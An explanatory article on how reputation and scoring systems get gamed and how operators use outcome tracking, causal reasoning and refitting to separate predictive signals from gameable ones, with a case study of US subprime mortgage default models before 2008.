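# Gaming resistance in AI-mediated reputation systems: telling predictive signals from gameable ones by tracking outcomes

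## What a reputation score measures and how it is gamed

A reputation system condenses information about how people, firms or software agents have behaved into a score, so that strangers can decide whom to trust. Credit scores do this for borrowers, star ratings for online sellers, and published report cards for surgeons. The auction site eBay made the idea familiar. In its early years, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and the site showed each user's running total next to their name. Such ratings give sellers a reason to treat a buyer well even if they may never deal with that buyer again, because later buyers will see what happened.

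A buyer finds a second-hand camera for $90 from an unfamiliar seller. The camera is worth $100 to the buyer if it arrives as described and nothing otherwise, so the buyer stands to gain $10 or lose $90. Buying makes sense only if the chance of a good delivery is above 90%. The buyer must estimate that chance from a page showing a star rating, a count of past sales and perhaps a badge for fast replies.

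The seller is the scored party. Each observable feature that goes into the score, such as the stars or the badge, is a signal. The outcome is what the score should predict, which here is whether the camera later arrives as described. Strictly speaking, a reputation score measures how earlier parties with similar signals turned out, and the buyer has to assume that this seller resembles them.

A seller can raise a reputation score by improving the service or by gaming the score. Hiring help to answer messages quickly and ship parcels on time improves both the signal (response time) and the outcome (on-time delivery). Installing a program that answers every message within seconds, while parcels ship as late as before, is gaming because it improves only the signal. The buyer sees the same badge in both cases, and drawing the exact line between improvement and gaming takes some causal reasoning.

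### How a model learns its weights

The operator of a reputation score uses past cases to decide how much each signal should count. Suppose that 950 of a marketplace's 1,000 sellers with a fast-reply badge delivered as described, compared with 800 of the 1,000 without it. The badge's weight is the difference, 15 percentage points. With dozens of signals, the operator fits a model, often a regression, to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the signals closest to the recorded outcomes. Each weight then gives the change in the forecast when that signal changes and the others stay the same.

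A camera buyer gains $5 on average by buying from a seller with the badge, who has a 95% chance of delivering well, and loses $10 on average by buying from one without it, whose chance is 80%. Buyers therefore choose sellers with the badge, which gives sellers a reason to get one.

Careful sellers happened to answer quickly, so the badge was correlated with good deliveries. That correlation was enough to fit the model, whether or not the badge caused good deliveries. The weights were fitted to data from sellers who did not yet have a reason to care about the badge.

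### The cycle of scoring and response

Suppose the operator publishes the ingredients of the score, or sellers guess them by watching who rises. 600 of the sellers without the badge then install the reply program and go on delivering well 80% of the time. Now 1,600 sellers have the badge and 1,430 of them, or about 89%, deliver as described, which is just under the buyer's threshold. A buyer who knew this would stop buying from anyone with the badge, including the 1,000 sellers who earned it. Buyers who still trust the old figure lose about 60 cents per purchase on average.

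When the new outcomes come in, the operator refits the model, and the badge's weight falls from 15 points to about 9. Sellers then look for whatever raises their scores under the new model. The operator's part of this cycle is called outcome tracking. It means recording what happened later and using the record to test, reweight or drop signals.

Researchers study this loop as performative prediction, which is prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of consumer credit, where customers alter their financial features to suit the model until it stops working. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which formalised the subject, notes that this is commonly seen as a "cat and mouse game", but adds that retraining may settle at a stable point. At that point, refitting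 the model to the data it has brought about leaves it unchanged.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a hopeful result of this kind. In its basic set-up, the average outcome is the sum of a stable part, such as a video's intrinsic quality, and a part the prediction itself produces, as when a platform displays a video more prominently because it forecasts a long watch time. If the prediction adds half its own value to the outcome, successive refits starting from zero give 1, 1.5, then 1.75 times the stable part, and approach 2. The forecasts end up inflated, but they rank the videos correctly. If the prediction's influence is strong enough to make the forecasts grow without limit, a penalty that shrinks them at each refit prevents this.

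This does not guarantee protection against gaming. In Hardt's basic model, deployment can change how common each combination of features is, but a given combination keeps the same stable part from one round to the next. Faking breaks that assumption by changing what a feature means. The badge that used to pick out careful sellers now also picks out owners of reply programs.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

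Two observations from the 1970s describe this decay, and popular use has blurred both. One is by the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about central banks. According to his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), banks began using monetary targets in the early 1970s, and each chose the measure of the money supply that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and high inflation might explain some of that, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and says he based it on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target,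 it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. One of Campbell's illustrations was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, police and prosecutors treated burglars more leniently if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. These deals made both the clearance rate and the justice burglars received unreliable. Campbell also pointed out that people in Chicago distrusted the voting statistics, despite their safeguards, but trusted the census, which was barely guarded. Votes decided jobs and money, while the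 census had until then decided very little.

In the camera sellers' case, the badge stops predicting deliveries, as Goodhart's law describes, and a seller spends an afternoon on the inbox when there are parcels to pack, as Campbell's law describes. Goodhart adds that an authority that has announced a target wants to show success, and may ignore manipulation when it notices it. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale could easily be tempted to do the same.

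Neither law gives the rate at which a signal collapses. Some signals survive decades of use and others become worthless within a month, and an operator cannot tell which are which from a general tendency to collapse.

### What keeps a signal informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence identifies a condition that helps with that sorting. He considers an employer who cannot observe applicants' productivity and judges them by their education instead. Education can separate good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money, time and effort overall to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone facing the same wage offer makes the same choice about education, and the employer learns nothing.

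Spence's example has two types of worker. Low types produce 1 and pay y for y units of education, while high types produce 2 and pay y/2. Education doesn't change what either type produces. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so workers choose either zero or y*. Low types choose zero if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. High types choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types perfectly, and each new round of hiring confirms the employer's rule.

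If the threshold is 1.5, a low type who meets it nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get for doing nothing. A high type nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If someone starts selling cheap diplomas, so that low types also pay y/2, they too net 1.25 and will all meet the threshold. Raising the threshold does not help, because both types will meet any threshold below 2 and neither will meet one above 2.

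A cheap signal can still meet the condition, which depends on the difference between the two costs. If the marketplace enforces a promise to refund the $90, the promise costs $4.50 per sale for a seller who fails on 5% of orders and $18 for one who fails on 20%. The reply program costs both sellers the same. Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from "indices", which they cannot, such as age. A scoring model uses both, but only signals can be gamed. An index can become a signal. For example, an account's opening date is an index only as long as accounts cannot be transferred.

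Informative signals can leave the people who send them worse off. If half the workers are of each type and nobody signals, everyone earns the average product of 1.5. With the signalling threshold at 1.5, low types get 1 and high types net 1.25, so both do worse than they would without signalling.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models how much faking to expect when a statistician fits weights on honest past data and then applies them to people who know the weights. Each person inflates each signal until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the score. In the simplest case, where the cost of faking grows with the square of the amount faked, each person inflates a signal with weight b and cost parameter c by b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. Doubling a signal's weight therefore doubles the faking and quadruples the error. People don't fake a signal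 with no weight, which fits Campbell's remark about the census.

In this simple case everybody inflates their score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the statistician can subtract the inflation from every score. People still have to spend resources on faking, because anyone who didn't would have the deduction taken from an uninflated score. Hennessy and Goodhart call the result an inefficient equilibrium. To make the correction, the statistician has to know how many resources faking takes, and a single deduction works only if that amount is the same for everyone. Where it differs, people's ranking depends partly on how easily they can cheat.

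### Where AI comes in

AI can take three different parts in all this, and they raise different problems.

An AI model can compute the score. Amazon calculated product ratings as an unweighted average until 2015, when, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*, it introduced a machine-learned model that favours newer, more helpful and verified reviews. Amazon still describes its ratings in much the same terms. It does not say whether it fits the weights to later outcomes, such as returned goods. This matters because even a very elaborate model may never be fitted to outcomes or tested against them.

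Reputation systems can also score AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that acts, buys or sells on someone's behalf. People who deal with these agents face the same problem as the camera buyer, so registries of AI agents have started to attach reputations to them. An agent may also read other parties' scores for its owner.

AI can also make signals easy to forge. A signal's cost of faking is whatever a scored party must spend to move it without improving the outcome. Amazon imposes a small one by not counting a star rating from someone without a verified purchase towards the product's overall rating until that person adds text, a picture or a video. Writing a paragraph about a toaster takes an honest customer a few minutes. It used to take a dishonest one about as long for each fake review, but a language model removes most of that work. In Spence's terms, the bad type's cost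 has dropped towards the good type's, and the signal can fail even though nobody has changed the scoring rule.

### Sybil identities

Many signals are counts of people, such as how many buyers left five stars or how many users vouch for an account. A Sybil identity is one of many false identities that a single actor runs to inflate its influence on such counts. The term comes from computer networks, where Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that a network without a central authority to certify identities cannot rule them out except under unrealistic assumptions. If the network requires each newcomer to prove itself by using computing power, an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as a hundred members. If it tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch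 for new ones also fails, because an attacker who controls as many identities as the rule requires for vouching can use them to admit any number of others. A marketplace has a central authority in its operator, but its counts are only as reliable as the operator's identity checks. Adding a fake reviewer takes only the money or effort needed to pass those checks. If new identities are easy to get, a seller with a bad record can also drop the name and start again.

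The fast-reply badge appeared to predict deliveries very well in the original records, with a 15-point difference, but it failed because a small program could produce it. Other signals are hard to fake but don't predict the outcome. An operator therefore has to check both how well each signal predicts the outcome and how hard it is to fake, and check again once the score is in use.

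## How outcome records separate gaming from improvement

When a refit lowers a badge's weight, the operator doesn't learn why. Sellers may have bought the badge without changing how they sell, or they may have improved while earning it but still not matched the first holders. Computer scientists at first assumed that everyone who changes a signal is faking, and later allowed for improvement.

### Strategic classification

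*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes scoring as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. If he would be rejected, he makes the lowest-cost change that gets him accepted, provided it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Every change Contestant makes is gaming, because in this game changing his features doesn't change what he is really like.

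Their example is a school that knows pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can buy books they won't read. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and parents will buy extra books for a place as long as they need fewer than 40. A threshold of 100 would let in families that started with as few as 61. With a threshold of 140, only families that started with more than 100 will qualify, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted, but families that started with 101 to 139 have to buy books they won't read.

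Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised threshold is close to the best Jury can do when every set of features has a price and moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, as with books. Their algorithm uses past cases to set the threshold. But Jury has to know how much people will spend to move up. If some parents can afford 80 extra books and others only 10, a threshold of 140 admits the wrong families. For general cost functions, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small adjustment improves, is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of local searches.

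Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would give up by changing each of 15 features. Removing a link defeats the message's purpose, while adding words sacrifices very little. They then simulated spammers' responses and deliberately gave the algorithm inaccurate estimates. It still classified more reviews correctly than a standard method did, even with a small amount of gaming. Because the responses were simulated, the test shows that the algorithm tolerates errors in these estimates only if spammers respond roughly as modeled.

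Many operators prefer to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Operators can instead raise the threshold, but that treats a seller who hires a second packer the same as one who installs a reply program.

### A causal definition of gaming

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) distinguish gaming from improvement by asking what a change in behaviour causes. They imagine a software company that gives higher scores to job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, applicants who write more of it to get the job raise both their score and their skill. If skilled engineers contribute more because they are already skilled, the extra contributions raise only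 the score. Past data on contributions and skill can look the same in both cases.

To define improvement, they compare average outcomes with and without people's responses to the rule. If Y is the outcome and f the rule, then

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, some people may be gaming a rule that incentivises improvement overall. The same difference can be calculated for people with a particular set of features.

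Rewarding non-causal signals doesn't always lead to gaming, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose a score counts buyers' thank-you messages, which follow good deliveries but don't cause them. The score will improve deliveries if the easiest way for sellers to get more messages is to pack parcels better, but not if it is easier to fake the messages. An operator therefore has to know both what causes the outcome and how hard each way of changing the signal is.

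Their main result is that designing a rule that incentivises improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose a procedure took data and costs and either returned such a rule or reported that none existed. We could give it data on contributions and skill, with skill as the outcome and costs set so that people can change only their contributions. If it returned a rule, contributions must cause skill, and if it reported that none existed, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables would reveal the direction of every link. Those directions can't in general be determined from records of how variables move together, so no such procedure can work from records alone.

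The proof assumes that if one variable causes another, some change to the first raises the average of the second. This assumption can fail, for instance when a cause makes outcomes more variable without changing their average. Miller and colleagues also say they have not shown the task to be impossible. An operator who controls the score can run experiments, which can reveal which of two linked variables causes the other.

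### The badge and the training course

A marketplace has 1,000 sellers, of whom 700 are good (they deliver as described). A trade association has given its badge to 620 sellers, 560 good and 60 bad, so about 90% of badge holders are good, compared with 37% of the other 380 sellers. The operator starts to rank badge holders higher, and 80% of the sellers without a badge (112 good and 192 bad) buy one. The marketplace still has 700 good sellers, but the badge now has 924 holders, of whom 672, or 73%, are good.

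Now suppose the association awards the badge for completing a course on packing and shipping. The same 304 sellers take the course, and it turns half of the bad ones into good ones, adding 96 good sellers.

| Share of good sellers among | Before | After buying the badge | After taking the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| All badge holders | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| Sellers who never get the badge | 37% | 37% | 37% |
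| The 304 new holders | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| All sellers | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The share of good sellers among badge holders falls in both cases, so a fall is not evidence of gaming. Badge holders are also still better than other sellers in both cases. Even when the new holders simply bought the badge, the gap is 36 percentage points, because the original 620 holders are still in the group. A model fitted to the new outcomes would still give the badge a large weight, and sellers would keep paying for a badge that doesn't improve their deliveries.

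The success rate of new badge holders stays at 37% if they bought the badge and rises by 32 points if they took the course. To see this difference, the operator needs to know when each seller got the badge and how that seller's orders went before and after.

Comparing new holders with sellers who never got the badge works here only because good and bad sellers were equally likely to buy it. If 126 good sellers and 178 bad ones had bought it, 41% of the buyers would be good, against 18% of the rest, and a worthless badge would seem to add 23 percentage points. Comparing each seller's records before and after getting the badge avoids this mistake. The operator should also subtract any change among sellers without the badge over the same period, in case a postal strike or a new courier affected everyone. Even then, the badge will look useful if a seller buys it in the same month as hiring a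 packer.

Randomisation also solves this problem. The operator chooses half of the sellers at random, tells them that the badge will count towards their ranking, and ignores it for the other half. It then compares the two halves, including sellers without the badge. If sellers can simply buy the badge, about 350 of the 500 sellers in each half will be good. If the badge requires the course, the half in which it counts will have about 398 good sellers. This difference estimates I(f) directly, since Miller and colleagues describe improvement as the effect of exposing people to the rule. Dividing the 48 extra good sellers by the 152 who took the course again gives 32 points.

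### Scoring rules as experiments

Operators often change their scoring rules, and each change tests what people will do for a better score and whether their outcomes improve too. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) turns this into a method. One example is the discount car insurers give to drivers who have taken a driving course. By varying the discount, an insurer can find out whether the course makes people safer or only careful drivers used to take it.

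In Shavit and colleagues' algorithm, the operator first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome, then does the same with one rule per visible signal, each rewarding only that signal. With d signals this takes d + 1 rounds. Suppose that rewarding a packing course raises the success rate by 8 points, rewarding insured shipping raises it by 6, and rewarding fast replies has no effect. The algorithm sets the weights in the proportion 8 to 6 to 0 and scales them so that their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The expected gain is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10 points, more than either signal achieves alone. The gains can be added this way because the algorithm assumes that the burden of effort grows with the square of the effort, which makes people's effort proportional to the weight.

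The operator doesn't need to know what people do to raise a signal, or which hidden qualities matter. The method avoids the difficulty that Miller and colleagues identified because it creates new data instead of relying on old records.

A rule that improves outcomes may still predict them badly. Shavit and colleagues imagine an insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, so driving a minivan helps predict accidents, although buying one makes nobody safer. People who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, so rewarding car ownership reduces accidents even though ownership has no direct effect on them. The licence has a small direct benefit because holders understand how motorcyclists behave, but learning to ride also makes them more reckless, and rewarding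 the licence leads to more accidents overall.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary refitting can reveal causal signals without a planned series of tests. In its example, a university finds that high-school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If admissions reward grades, applicants study more and later do better, which confirms the weight on grades. If admissions reward cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit day. Cars then predict success less well, and the next refit reduces their weight.

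In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of the signals plus noise, and the true weight of a non-causal signal is zero. Each person has a budget and spends it on the signal with the highest published weight per unit of cost. Past data alone may not identify the true weights. If two signals have always had the same value, any split of the weight between them fits the data equally well. Once people raise one signal but not the other, different splits give different forecasts, and the operator can estimate the true split.

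This works only for signals that people change. Suppose everyone starts at zero on two signals and can add one unit to either, and a unit of the second improves the outcome twice as much. If the first published rule favours the first signal, everyone raises that one. The operator refits the rule and correctly estimates the first signal's weight as 1. There is no data on the second signal, and a common way of breaking ties sets its weight to zero. Nobody then tries the better signal, however many times the operator refits. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving untried signals a large weight so that somebody will try them. With enough people in each round, the estimates then approach the true weights for every signal.

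The result applies only to real changes, such as studying for an exam, and excludes cheating. In a reputation system, if sellers forge certificates for the packing course, their deliveries won't improve, and the certificate will lose weight in the next refit even if the course works well. The operator should then stop trusting the certificate, but this isn't a reason to give up on the course.

Signals can also affect each other. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank whose applicants can rearrange their spending across credit cards, which only makes them look more creditworthy, or take a money-management course, which may actually help. Each applicant picks the easiest way to qualify. If the bank stops rewarding the credit-card pattern, some of those who would have used it take the course instead, so dropping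 one signal can replace gaming with improvement. Rewarding signals one at a time would not show the bank which one applicants choose when several count. Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for choosing the criteria that produce the most good loans and no bad ones. They also show that finding the best criteria becomes computationally hard if the bank will accept a limited number of bad loans.

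### Missing and late outcomes

All these comparisons need outcomes for people with low scores, which operators often don't have. A lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepted, and a marketplace sees deliveries only from sellers whom buyers chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A surgeon who turns away risky patients creates a similar gap. If buyers in the badge example had bought only from badge holders, the other 380 sellers would have had no orders, and the operator could not have known that 37% of them were good. When 304 of them later got badges, the operator would have had no earlier outcomes to compare with their new ones.

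Accepted applicants are a poor guide to rejected ones, even those with the same score. A loan officer who overrides a low score usually has a reason, such as a new job that the score doesn't yet reflect. The low scorers who got loans therefore probably repaid more often than those who were rejected would have.

The standard remedy is to accept some people at random. In the example, the operator could pick 100 of the 380 sellers at random and send each a trial order. About 37 would deliver as described, with a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to later detect the course's 32-point effect, but not a 5-point effect. When the operator refits the model, each trial result represents 3.8 sellers. At $90 an order, refunding the 63 failures would cost $5,670, compared with about $900 if the orders had gone to badge holders.

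Banks lose more on each mistake. Bechavod and colleagues note that a bank may not want to lend "blindly" just to learn which features predict repayment. It could limit its losses by randomising only among applicants just below the threshold, but it would then learn only about those applicants. Making the trial loans small would also limit losses, but the bank would then learn only about small loans.

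Outcomes also take time to observe. With 20 signals, the algorithm of Shavit and colleagues needs 21 rounds. If the outcome is the repayment of a three-year loan, running the rounds one after another takes 63 years. The bank could test all 21 rules at once on separate groups and finish in three years, but each group would have to know its own rule and respond only to that one. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods mainly for cases with a short delay between decision and outcome, and warn that predictions get considerably worse during the tests. They also assume that new people arrive in every round, but sellers may stay for years, and those who took a course in the second round still have their skills in the third.

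An operator that can't wait for the final outcome may use an early stand-in, such as the first few payments on a loan. This speeds up learning but gives borrowers a new signal to game, because someone who intends to default can easily make one payment first.

### When refitting settles on the wrong rule

Even with complete and prompt outcomes, repeated refitting may not lead to the best rule. *Performative Prediction* explains why by distinguishing optimal rules from stable ones. Let θ be the weights of a rule and D(θ) the data that result once people have responded to it. The optimal rule has the lowest average loss when each rule is evaluated on its own D(θ). A stable rule, which refitting leaves unchanged, has the lowest average loss when all rules are evaluated on the data the stable rule produces. Another rule might do better on the data it would produce, but refitting cannot account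 for this because each refit treats the latest data as fixed. Strategic classification is a special case in which people produce D(θ) by choosing the features that give them the largest net benefit.

In a hypothetical marketplace, two groups of sellers would deliver well 70% and 30% of the time if nobody published a forecast. Publishing forecasts changes these rates, perhaps because good sellers get more business and can afford better packaging. For every 10 points by which a forecast differs from 50%, the true rate moves another 2 points away from 50%. Repeatedly refitting the forecasts to outcomes leads to 75% and 25%, which match the delivery rates they produce. Forecasts of about 83% and 17% have the lowest average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the refitted forecasts. They are too extreme, since the true rates become 77% and 23%, but they make deliveries more predictable.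 The weaker sellers deliver worse as a result, so a marketplace operator who cares about buyers might well prefer the stable forecasts of 75% and 25%.

In other cases the stable rule is the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems of this kind. In one version, the rule is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data shift to z = 0.75θ in response, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so an operator that starts at 1 refits to 0.75, then to 0.56, and gradually approaches the stable rule, zero. Although each refit is the best choice for the previous round's data, the loss on the data each rule produces is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches zero, the highest value possible.

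Refitting may also never settle. Suppose a seller becomes careless when the forecast of success is 50% or more and careful when it is lower. A forecast of 100% leads to failure, refitting lowers the forecast to 0%, the seller then succeeds, and the cycle repeats. A constant forecast of 50% would have a quarter of the squared error.

*Performative Prediction* proves that refitting converges to a single stable rule if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. It also bounds the distance between stable and optimal rules, and the bound tightens as the response gets weaker. But in the example with θ and z, the bound is too loose to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* recommends estimating how people respond to different rules and then choosing the rule that does best once they have responded. The operator can make that estimate only after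 trying different rules.

### Using causal signals only

A simpler policy would be to score people only on causal signals. Anyone who really raises such a signal also improves the outcome, provided the change has no harmful side effects, so the operator would have less reason to worry about how people respond. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give the most direct argument for this policy in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, where they prove that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal signals makes no errors once people have responded to it.

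Suppose an applicant repays a loan if income and family help total at least $30,000 a year. Family help is either nothing or $10,000, and the bank cannot see which, so it cannot tell whether an applicant earning between $20,000 and $30,000 would repay. The bank lends only to applicants with incomes of at least $30,000. If applicants are able and willing to raise their incomes by $10,000 to get the loan, everyone in that range does so and repays. Those whom the bank still refuses had less than $20,000 to begin with and would have defaulted. The threshold also works if applicants can raise their incomes by more than $10,000. If they can manage only $5,000, the bank wrongly refuses someone who earns $22,000 and gets $10,000 from family.

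The proof requires that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range, that everyone in this range can leave it, and that the signals and the hidden factor together fully determine the outcome. Góis and colleagues acknowledge the first two conditions as limitations. The second may not hold for loans, for example, because few applicants can get a $10,000 raise in order to qualify.

Their second theorem drops these conditions and lets chance affect the outcome. If a rule is fitted to data from before anyone adapted, its later loss has an upper limit when it uses only causal signals. The loss has no limit when the rule uses all signals, because people can change the non-causal ones until they no longer relate to the outcome as they did in the original data. The size of this contrast depends partly on the measure of loss. Góis and colleagues use cross-entropy, which grows without limit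 as a forecast becomes confidently wrong, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Dropping the other signals also loses useful information. In the badge example, before the badge goes on sale, an operator that calls badge holders good and everyone else bad makes 200 mistakes. Without the badge, the operator's best option is to call everyone good, which produces 300 mistakes. After 304 sellers have bought the badge, using it still produces only 280 mistakes, and it becomes useless for prediction only when everyone has it. But a saving of 20 mistakes is small when 304 sellers have paid for the badge to no purpose, so an operator would probably be right to drop it at this point, though not at the start.

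*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites a finding by Hardt and Kim that using only causal variables also makes predictions less accurate on real data. In the paper's own tests, a method designed to favour causal variables was not drastically less accurate than the ordinary version, though it still used some non-causal variables. In the simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best rule gradually puts less weight on the non-causal signal as people become willing to spend more on changing their features, and ignores it only when they will spend enough.

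Causal signals are not automatically safe either. Income helps people repay loans, but applicants can lie about it. The motorcycle licence by itself reduces accidents, but an insurer that rewards it gets more accidents. Góis and colleagues, like Bechavod and colleagues, assume that people really change causal signals rather than fake them.

Góis and colleagues show that when an operator begins to anticipate gaming, it accepts fewer people, and the people being scored are worse off in the short run. They can gain in the long run if a wrong acceptance would have hurt them, as when someone gets a mortgage and then loses the house, but only if the harm avoided outweighs the extra effort and the lost acceptances.

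It is better to judge each signal separately, as in a field experiment in Kenya that used an estimator accounting for measurements of how hard each signal was to fake. An operator can then keep a non-causal signal that nobody can fake, such as the age of a non-transferable account.

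## Mortgage default models in the United States before 2008

A signal can stop predicting an outcome even when nobody fakes it, because what it predicts may depend on how its users behave. This happened to credit scores in the American market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with recent credit problems. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006, meaning they bundled the loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors and rating agencies relied on statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default. The models used real repayment records, but they badly underestimated defaults in the years before the financial crisis.

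### A default model that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, reconstructed this failure using records of about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They fitted a default model to the loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans on average. They used it to predict defaults on loans from 2001 onwards, when the average was about 70%.

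The model was a logistic regression, which estimated the probability of default within two years as 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a weighted sum of the signals. One of the main signals was the FICO score, the standard American credit score, which is based on a person's history of borrowing and repayment but not on their income or assets. Another was the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The model also used the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets.

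| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Borrowers looked safer on paper as the errors grew. Their average FICO score rose from 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006.

The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low FICO scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation. For loans made in 2006, the error was about a third smaller when the borrower's FICO score was 70 points higher. When Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models for borrowers with little and full documentation and updated them each year, the 2006 errors were 20.1 and 9.8 points, respectively.

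They also checked whether such a model would have failed anyway. They fitted one to poorly documented loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. Both predictions were off by about 1 point, an error they could not distinguish from zero. The method therefore worked from one year to the next as long as lenders kept most of their loans.

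### Why the same score came to mean more risk

Rajan and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the loss of soft information, which is anything relevant to repayment that a lender can find out but cannot easily prove to an investor. For example, a loan officer may learn that an applicant is about to lose a job, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of a house. Finding this out takes time, and a lender has less reason to do it if somebody else will bear the loss.

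Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, loan-to-value ratio and documents, but 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. A loan officer can tell them apart for $500 per applicant. Each loan earns $6,000 before defaults, and a default costs $40,000. A loan to a safe applicant makes $4,000 on average, while a loan to a risky one loses $14,000. A lender that keeps all its loans can spend $50,000 on screening to avoid an expected $280,000 in losses.

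Now suppose the lender sells half its loans, chosen at random by investors who see only the recorded variables. If the investors believe that the lender screens its applicants, they pay enough to give it a $4,000 profit on every loan they buy, whether safe or risky. Rejecting the 20 risky applicants saves the lender $140,000 on the ten loans it would have kept but forgoes $40,000 in profit on the ten it would have sold. The net gain of $100,000 still covers the cost of screening. But if the lender sells 80% of its loans, rejecting the risky applicants saves $56,000 and forgoes $64,000, so the lender would not reject them even if screening were free. In this example, screening is unprofitable when the lender sells more than about 64% of its loans.

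Investors may realise this and pay less. In the model that Rajan and colleagues use, they do, but they pay the same lower price for every loan with the same recorded variables, so a lender still gets no reward for screening carefully.

Among borrowers with these recorded variables, 5% default with screening and 14% default without it, even though the applicants are the same people and have faked nothing. A model fitted to the earlier loans underestimates defaults because its data include only applicants who passed the loan officer's check, and it applies their default rate to people who would not have passed. This is a case of selective labels. It is also a case of performative prediction, because relying on recorded variables to value loans changed the default rate among borrowers with a given score.

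Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information, so they looked for its effect on interest rates. A lender with information beyond a borrower's credit score can charge different rates to people with the same score. In 1997 the FICO score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in rates, and by 2006 50%. Among borrowers with the same score, the spread of rates shrank by about 6.8% a year for scores from 500 to 599 and by 2.5% for scores of 600 or more. This evidence is indirect, but it fits their explanation better than the main alternative they consider, that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. In that case lenders would have charged those borrowers more, and the spread would have grown.

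The rating agencies seem to have missed the change or ignored it. Investors in the top-rated securities had a cushion because holders of lower-rated securities took the first losses. For loans from 2005 and 2006, the size of this cushion was only weakly related to how much the default model underestimated losses. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had fallen.

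### Falling house prices and later model failures

House prices also affect defaults, because an owner who is struggling to pay can often sell a home that has gained value instead of defaulting. But house prices cannot explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, since the national index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

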